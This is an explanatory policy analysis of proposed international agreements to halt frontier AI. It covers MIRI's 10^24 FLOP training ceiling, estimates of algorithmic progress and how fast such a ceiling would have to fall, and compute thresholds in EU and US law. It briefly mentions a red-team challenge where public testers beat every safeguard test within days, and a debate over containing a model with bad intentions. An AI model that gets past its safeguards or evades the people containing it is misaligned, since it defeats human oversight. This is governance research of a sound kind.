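The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover methods for training across scattered sites and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this work into research that may continue under monitoring and research that nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

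Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They defend the ban partly because better algorithms usually cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, which would force inspectors to look for ever smaller clusters until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They worry more about sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress, and another such invention could come with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the ceiling would be irrelevant.

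The restrictions on algorithmic research would be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and think that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. Yet about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a new idea may need only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. The agreement also leaves clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored, and eight would have been enough for about half of the innovations studied by Barnett, one of the agreement's four main authors. The restrictions would probably slow algorithmic progress a good deal, since most researchers want legal jobs and publications, but it would be optimistic to assume that progress would stop.

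### Why 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* begins by acknowledging that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws do not answer the question, because they predict loss rather than abilities and assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

MIRI put the ceiling below the frontier, although it did not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. It justifies this by comparing the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier, had used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

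Uncertainty is a good reason to stop early, but someone equally cautious could defend a ceiling of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP. MIRI says that it is not attached to its figures and that the ceiling is a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP will remain too little even if some researchers secretly go on improving the methods.

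Other considerations favor a lower ceiling. MIRI thought existing models might already be close to dangerous abilities, since companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also expected an agreement to take one to two years to come into effect, during which time the model that a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce would become more capable. If algorithms improved threefold a year after DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, a permitted run could have matched that model by about April 2026, so most of the margin between the ceiling and that model has already gone.

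A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can spot a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips much more easily than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but MIRI decided not to give this much weight. It also didn't try to set the limit exactly at the point where progress would stop. Someone worried about jobs might want that, because even a slightly better model could put people out of work. MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence, and it expects the truly dangerous level to lie above the present frontier, though it can't tell how far above.

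Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below the existing maximum. Finke notes, however, that several parties broke the treaty in spirit or outright, and that Japan eventually gave notice that it would leave.

### Who may move the line

The technical body can propose new thresholds when its tests of permitted models show that the old ones no longer fit. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. All parties meet every three years to review how the agreement is working.

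Scher and colleagues see the veto as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but it can also block reductions. If algorithms improved threefold despite the research ban and the Director-General cut the ceiling to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, either country could restore the old ceiling a month later by withholding its consent. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let a simple majority of the council members voting decide, which makes the ceiling easier both to lower and to raise. The majority rule looks better for a ceiling that may have to come down regularly, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it.

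Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for raising or lifting the limits but leave the details open. One is a strong field of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with several years of success behind it. Experts would have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls against misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring, much like the consortium that *Taking control* would have exempted from the start. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

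The agreement has no expiry date. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still be subject to "protective actions" if there were credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. These could include sabotage and military strikes, normally after sanctions and diplomacy had failed. The agreement thus provides a legal basis for the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed. Countries that carry out an attack must explain it publicly and stop when the threat is gone.

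### The case against smaller first steps

The annotations to the If Anyone Builds It draft advise governments that take the risk seriously against beginning with a milder measure, such as tracking chips so that they could stop development later. They argue that the situation is already clearly out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

Scher and colleagues add that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control every copy of it. Waiting also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues think probably do not exist yet. They reject a halt by one country because, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer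 might take a couple of years to catch up.

But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not exist. They sketch a gradual route to one, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI and start tracking chips. Later they would warn each other before large training runs, then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage.

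The early stages would not limit training, so they are the smaller steps that the annotations warn against, now used as preparation. This is sensible politics, since no country is going to surrender its data centers immediately. But under the agreement's rules, every model that developers finish during the first three stages would be legal to use afterwards.

### The missing exit plan

Critics who want to keep scaling AI under supervision object that MIRI has no real plan for ending the halt. The conditions for ending it include successful alignment research, yet the agreement would slow that research by banning related work and denying researchers stronger models to study. The critics hope to scale up to the most powerful models that people can confidently control, well beyond today's but short of superintelligence, and to use them for much of the safety work. They also doubt that a halt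 could last for decades. One critic reported that such agreements often broke down in war games, and if that happened in reality, the world would have lost years in which it could have made progress on safety.

A defender of the agreement replied that it does have a way out of the restrictions, because it creates a body that can change the rules. The body can let developers proceed once they make a credible case that a system is safe. The defender argued that setting more specific conditions now would be guesswork, and that the people in charge at the time will know more. Researchers who need more compute for a particular safety experiment could also apply for it, and the body could ask independent experts whether the request was justified.

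The critics answered that once the body approved further scaling, the result would be much the same as their own plan. This is largely true, since both sides accept an international authority that lets development continue given sufficient evidence, but they disagree about what would count as sufficient. The critics would accept a demonstration that people can contain a model even if it has bad intentions. MIRI thinks it unlikely that anyone could be justifiably confident of controlling early human-level AI that way, and wants a mature science of alignment first. Under the same treaty text, the halt might therefore last a few years by the critics' standard and decades by MIRI's.

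Finke tries to fill the gap in a paper that examines eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements, among them the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the START treaty on nuclear arms. None sets criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a country may leave before then. MIRI's vagueness is therefore normal for a treaty, though few treaties have required countries to give up so much for an unknown period.

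Finke rates possible conditions for ending the limits by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily countries can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a precedent. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness scores highest on accuracy but is harder to verify than a fixed date. MIRI's condition of a global AI project scores poorly on sovereignty and precedent. If a particular country had to join before the limits could end, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

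A condition that is easier to measure would be that paid testers fail to get harmful output from a model above some level of capability. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Such a condition would need a long test with many attackers, and it would address the risk of misuse better than the risk of an AI acting on its own.

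Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. A new organisation would use that time to write the conditions for relaxing the limits, and the signatories would then need to approve them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave on four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center.

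This reverses the effect of a deadlock between the United States and China, which would leave the ceiling in place under MIRI's version but eventually end it under Finke's. Under Finke's version, a country that wanted to resume the race would only have to refuse every proposal until the term ran out. Governments would probably agree to a five-year ban much more readily than to an unlimited one. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough.

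## How fast a ceiling must fall as algorithms improve

Yudkowsky and Miotti both expected governments to lower the ceiling as algorithms improved, but neither worked out how fast. The rate depends on h, the number of months in which better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability. To hold the best permitted model at a constant level, the ceiling after t months has to be

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

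where C0 is the ceiling on the first day. Researchers usually report a yearly factor, a, which converts to h = 12 ÷ log2(a). A threefold gain each year means an h of 7.6 months.

Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's agreement, and h is eight months. The ceiling drops to 5 × 10^23 after eight months and to 1.25 × 10^23 after two years. A hundredfold cut takes log2(100) ≈ 6.64 halvings, so the ceiling reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 53 months.

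By then a few chips are enough to break the rule. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but 18 days to complete one of 10^22 FLOP. MIRI gives shorter times for the same chips because it assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Inspection gets harder at the same pace. Suppose inspectors want to find every cluster that could exceed the ceiling by running for 90 days. At first, such a cluster needs about 320 H100s, which would cost some $10 million at 2025 prices. After little more than a year it needs fewer than 100, and Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult at that point. After 53 months it needs about three, which would cost $100,000, and inspectors who started with data centers would be checking single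 servers in universities and small companies.

| h | Gain per year | Ceiling reaches 10^22 after | Ceiling after three years | Time for that run on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | × 8 | 27 months | 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.5 days |
| 8 months | × 2.8 | 53 months | 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 80 days |
| 16 months | × 1.7 | 106 months | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP | about a year |

Inspectors would have this work even if the ceiling stayed fixed, because small clusters become more dangerous as algorithms improve. A fixed ceiling would just make some of the dangerous runs legal. Developers might also learn to train one model across many small clusters, each of them legal. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests responding by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size, which would mean even more inspections.

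### How researchers measure h

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers used a scaling law in which a model's loss depends on its number of parameters and its amount of training data. They assumed that parameters and data each become more effective at a constant yearly rate, then found the rates that best fitted the models' scores on standard collections of text. The 95% confidence interval for h is about 5 to 14 months, so the ceiling in the example could take anywhere from 33 to 93 months to reach 10^22 FLOP.

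That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because its data stop in 2023 and it leaves out everything developers do after pre-training. It also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, as Anson Ho, one of its lead researchers, acknowledges in Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. One critic calculated that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

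Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, placed 179 models on it and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of a developer's algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods. It averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore cut the natural logarithm of its compute by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, each year without losing capability. That means dividing compute by e^1.77, or about 6, each year, which gives an h of 4.6 months.

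The weak point is the estimate of k, the factor by which algorithms improve each year. Estimating it from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. The full range runs from 1 to 50, and at 1 the ceiling would never have to fall.

Regulators mostly need to know how quickly someone can reproduce a known capability with less compute. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures this directly by tracking the smallest training run that had reached each level on an index of benchmarks by each date. The median gain across levels was 16-fold a year and the weighted average about 60-fold, but individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

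One critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high average. Without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable, partly because developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks. Yet when pressed for a forecast, the critic expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold in a year. The analyst expected it to fall 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

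Ho's best guess in the 2026 review is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching GPT-2's loss took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, a simpler historical figure equal to about 2.5-fold a year.

All of these figures come from models that developers happened to release. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment instead. They chose a typical public training recipe and data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. That range is misleadingly narrow because it reflects only the noise within the experiment. The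 models were tiny, and the experiment left out post-training and synthetic data (data generated by other models).

| Source | What was measured | Gain per year | h | 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small controlled runs, 2019–2025 | × 1.57 | 18 months | 122 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | × 2.5 | 9 months | 59 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | × 2.8 | 8 months | 53 months |
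| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | × 6 | 4.6 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, 2026 | × 10 | 3.6 months | 24 months |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Smallest run for each score, 2023–2025 | × 16 to × 60 | 2–3 months | 14–20 months |

A ceiling might therefore have to fall a hundredfold in just over a year or in ten years, depending on the estimate. The estimates that include recent post-training are the fastest and probably the most relevant to anyone trying to build a capable model on a small budget, but they are also the noisiest. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 240-million-fold efficiency gain per year.

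### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements save a larger share in larger runs. By their extrapolation, efficiency rose 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two such improvements, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. For small runs, all the improvements they could identify raised efficiency less than 100-fold in total.

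*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study to estimate the gain from 2017 to 2025. The gain is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did (h of about seven months), but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP (h of about 13 months). Nearly all of the smaller gain came from the switch to transformers, which developers can't make a second time. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would hold up better than MIRI assumes, and that this weakens the case for banning research.

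This correction is real but easy to apply too strongly, because it relies on extrapolating from tiny models. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is also a million times higher than the level in Forethought's example, so a developer just under it could still get much of the benefit of large-scale methods. The effect would grow as the ceiling fell. h would therefore lengthen, and a schedule that kept halving the ceiling every eight months would gradually become stricter than its designers intended.

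Better data may have the opposite effect. In Patel and Han's experiment, improvements in data contributed a factor of 12 and improvements in models a factor of 3.7. They suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little spare capacity, while a large model can absorb much low-quality text. If so, developers limited to small models by a low ceiling could still use the improvements that help those models most. Ho thinks better data also explains recent progress more easily than scale does, since models improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute.

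The right value of h also depends on who is training the model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company can keep its innovations secret, so smaller developers may improve more slowly. A covert project without the leading labs' methods would then have a longer h than those labs. Regulators can't rely on this difference for long if researchers change jobs or someone steals the code.

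### Whether a limit slows the research

A limit on compute might also lengthen h by making research harder. Even a very low cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, but the compute needed for innovations is rising. Excluding those that took almost none, the total compute used in experiments for each innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP of experiments. Developers could still divide that total into many runs below the ceiling.

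A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A ceiling in FLOP would not have affected such work, but a limit on cluster size might have stopped it.

Economists have tried to describe the relationship more generally. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve according to

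dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. In the long run, A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth of research compute halves, so does the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If research compute stops growing, algorithms still improve but ever more slowly, and h lengthens roughly in proportion to the time that has passed.

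If this model is right, limiting all research compute would largely solve the problem of the falling ceiling. But its main assumption is that compute, not researchers, holds back progress, and Whitfill and colleagues adopted this partly because it simplifies the mathematics. They tested a different part of the model, the link between training compute and the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. That link fitted the results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 quite well, but this doesn't show that experiments drive algorithmic progress.

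Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of research staff and compute as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. They used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. Extra researchers can make up for missing compute if the elasticity is above 1, but compute becomes a bottleneck if it is below 1. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

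They got contradictory estimates from their 27 yearly observations, depending on how they measured research compute. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured research compute in FLOP, but −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero, when they measured it by the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models. They had no direct data on research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

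Under the second version, which otherwise seems to favor a limit, a ceiling on training runs would increase the number of full-scale experiments a lab can do. That number is research compute divided by the size of the largest run, and a ceiling makes that run smaller. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, working at 40% of full speed, could complete about 10,000 full-scale runs a year. The lab would have more full-scale experiments than ever, all at the size where it needed better algorithms. Barnett likewise expects scarce compute to push researchers toward innovations that suit small systems.

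Gundlach and colleagues point to an effect in the other direction. Some innovations show little benefit in small training runs, so researchers who can't train large models may never recognise their value. This would protect the world from methods whose benefits appear only at 10^26 FLOP, but would do little about methods that already work at 10^23.

AI researchers disagree about how important compute is. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, while others saw it as a possible physical barrier to explosive growth.

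Better judgement about which experiments to run could replace some of the missing compute, and AI systems may increasingly supply that judgement. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently AI systems use experimental compute when they do research. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 did better when it spent more computation on reasoning. Its most intensive setup was 1.38 times as efficient as its ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more, but the 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so moving to that setup may have brought no gain.

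If AI systems took over much of the research, h could get shorter each year even with constant compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, and that it is rising. Above the 15% threshold, no constant h would be short enough for long.

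A ceiling on training runs alone would probably slow algorithmic progress only a little, because labs could use the rest of their chips for experiments. A limit on research compute would slow it more, though nobody has good evidence on how much. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems right if h is two or three months, but much less certain if h is 13 months.

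### What the ceiling does not count

Even with a perfect estimate of h for training, developers could make a model more capable in other ways. The first is to train it further after the main run. According to Ho's review, early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If h is eight months, a tenfold gain cancels 27 months of cuts to the ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

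Regulators can count the compute used in post-training, as MIRI's agreement does, but this only partly helps because a good technique may improve the model a lot while adding little compute. According to the review, the usual gain from a single post-training innovation is five- to thirtyfold.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to deal with. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Developers normally count only the compute used for the smaller model. If a ceiling leaves older, larger models in use, anyone with access to one could pass some of its abilities to a new model below the limit.

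A rule could count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. Inspectors would then have to establish where the training data came from, and much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems. The rule might also catch developers who never intended to copy anything. Distillation mostly helps developers catch up with existing models, so it threatens a ceiling meant to push capabilities below today's level more than one meant only to stop them from rising further.

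The last gap is that a ceiling on training compute doesn't limit the compute a model uses to answer. Under the trade-off between the two that Erdil and colleagues assumed, a developer who used up to 100 times as much compute on each answer could also offset about 27 months of cuts to the ceiling. Such answers would be too expensive for most products, but perhaps not for a government or a lab automating its own research.

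Controlling this use is harder than controlling training. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Very heavy use would still need a large cluster, which inspectors might already be watching. The ceiling would therefore work best against widely available services and large illegal projects, and be least effective against a small group that ran an existing model for a long time on one difficult problem.

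### Schedule, measurement or committee

The simplest way to lower the ceiling is to write a value of h into the agreement. Companies would know the limit years ahead, and no government could block a cut by withholding consent. The danger is choosing the wrong value. If the schedule assumes eight months and the true figure is four, the effective compute of the largest legal run doubles every eight months, as it would have under a fixed ceiling if the estimate had been right. After five years it has grown 180-fold. If the true figure is 16 months, the schedule is too strict, and effective compute falls to about a thirteenth of its starting level over the same period.

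Negotiators who fear a catastrophe would rather lower the ceiling too fast than too slowly. But a ceiling that falls tenfold a year soon requires inspectors to look for single chips, and it would ban a lot of harmless work if algorithms improve more slowly than estimated.

Regulators could instead measure progress and adjust the ceiling to match. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score, and rates this as moderately to highly feasible. An agreement that required regulators to approve large training runs would make the tracking easier, because they would know how much compute each run used. Missing compute figures are a major reason today's estimates have such wide error ranges.

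Regulators could also repeat Patel and Han's experiment at the ceiling, which would avoid extrapolating from tiny models. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars, by MIRI's estimate, and each cut to the ceiling would make the next test cheaper. But regulators would need the developers' best methods, and a company that expected sharing them to lower the ceiling would have a strong incentive to hide them. A covert project would not share its methods at all. Regulators' measurements would therefore tend to underestimate progress.

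Noisy estimates of progress are a further problem if the ceiling can only go down. Every overestimate would lower the limit permanently, while an underestimate would leave it where it was, so the errors would add up. Averaging several years of results would help with ordinary progress but delay the response to a sudden jump. Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test a method for spotting such jumps. It usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed. An alarm would therefore justify calling a meeting, but not cutting the ceiling automatically.

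A committee can consider evidence that no formula covers, such as a new method of distillation or a leak from a leading lab, but it is slow. At an h of eight months, effective compute under an unchanged ceiling grows 2.8-fold between yearly meetings and 23-fold over three years. At Ho's best guess, it grows tenfold in one year. To keep capabilities level, the committee would have to lower the ceiling in advance, based on a forecast, and would face pressure from every company affected.

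The most workable arrangement is probably a schedule that lowers the ceiling by default and a committee that can change the schedule after controlled tests. If the members can't agree, the ceiling keeps falling, whereas without a schedule it would stay where it was. The schedule should stop lowering the ceiling once inspectors could no longer enforce a lower one. Below that level, governments would have to rely on controlling research and the use of finished models.

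## Compute thresholds in law and how they are adjusted

Current laws use compute thresholds to trigger duties, not to forbid training. The thresholds matter for limits on training because they are the only practical experience governments have of writing a compute number into law and changing it. So far, governments have found it much harder to change the number than to set it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The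 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the American threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it had to report their training plans, their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler attribute the tenfold difference between the EU threshold and the general American one to different aims. The EU wanted to cover the most advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4, while the American threshold was above every known model and would have given warning of the next generation.

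California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, kept the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Both put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Number | Who may change it | Procedure | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, up or down | Delegated act, which Parliament or Council can block | None by April 2026 |
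| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Secretary of Commerce, up or down | Decision after consulting other departments | None before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | State legislature, up or down | New law, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | None known; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | State legislature, up or down | New law | None known |

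SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state body update the thresholds itself, according to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. That procedure would have been faster than the one in SB 53, which only lets the state's experts recommend updates.

### What goes into the total

The drafters also had to decide which computation to count. The EU counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

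Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of calculating the total in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre that does not represent the Commission's position. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of full speed they achieved. The second uses the model itself:

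training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active at each step and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. Even when some of the inputs are guesses, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two.

An error of that size hardly matters for a reporting duty, because frontier training compute doubles about every five months. It would matter more under a ceiling, where a developer could train a bigger model by choosing the method that gives the lower figure. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures so that regulators could investigate a mismatch.

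### Changing the European number

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act. Article 97(6) gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The two can also revoke the Commission's power, according to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97*.

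This is fairly quick for lawmaking. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by a factor of 1.5 in three months and 2.2 in six, so the Commission could keep up if it planned slightly ahead.

The delay has come earlier, while the Commission decides whether to act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update in April 2026, although experts and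 governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Frontier compute would have grown about threefold between Bertuzzi's two reports. After the EU simplified the AI Act in July 2026, *Chapter XI* still gave the Commission the power to change the threshold.

Regulators would probably lower a compute ceiling more slowly than the European experience with reporting thresholds suggests, because companies would have less reason to press for the change. The longer the Commission leaves its reporting threshold at 10^25, the more models it covers, which gives companies a reason to ask for an adjustment. If regulators were slow to lower a ceiling, better algorithms would make the largest legal model more capable, so companies would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

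*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests two ways the United States could update its thresholds faster. Congress could let an agency issue a new threshold before taking public comments. It could also require reviews at a set interval, since a survey found that federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law specified one. Neither change would have protected the American threshold from repeal, because it was set by executive order and the next president could revoke it on taking office.

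### How many models a number catches

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would cross each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected the total compute used for AI. The historical record suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year, and an outside forecast suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the outside forecast three times as much weight, a choice they acknowledged was subjective, and arrived at an estimate of 4.1-fold.

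They then assumed that 40% of this compute would train publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large as others received roughly ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, about 90% of the training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by each date, with the 90% interval in brackets.

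| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast has been reasonably accurate for the largest models. It allowed for up to five models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, which fits Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for that year's largest models. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% intervals. This is limited evidence, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and some of the intervals were very wide.

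The numbers only approximate how many models the EU would regulate. Some models never reach the European market, and the database includes only notable ones, so it probably misses some that crossed the threshold. Other forecasts are far less certain. Projections by Erben and colleagues for the year to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

### Pressure in both directions

Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because regulators have a limited number of people who can assess a model properly. The lower threshold would also cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

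Kumar and Manning's medians imply that raising a compute threshold tenfold delays the point at which it covers about two dozen models by roughly two years. The 10^25 threshold had covered 23 models by the end of 2024, the 10^26 threshold should cover 24 by the end of 2026, and the 10^27 threshold should cover 27 by the end of 2028. Regulators would have to multiply the threshold by about 3.2 every year to keep the total near two dozen.

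Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came close to the frontier with less than half the compute of the European threshold. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a threshold tied to a constant level of capability would fall from 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 to 1.2 × 10^23 four years later. The threshold that kept the number of covered models steady would be 10^27 FLOP by then, about 8,000 times higher.

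*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that a threshold near 10^23 would already cover more than 200 models, up from two in 2017. Many of these models are old and weak because they used less efficient methods. Erben and colleagues note that regulators might have to exempt models by date. The researchers would lower the threshold only as a last resort, and prefer to deal with the spread of known capabilities by other means.

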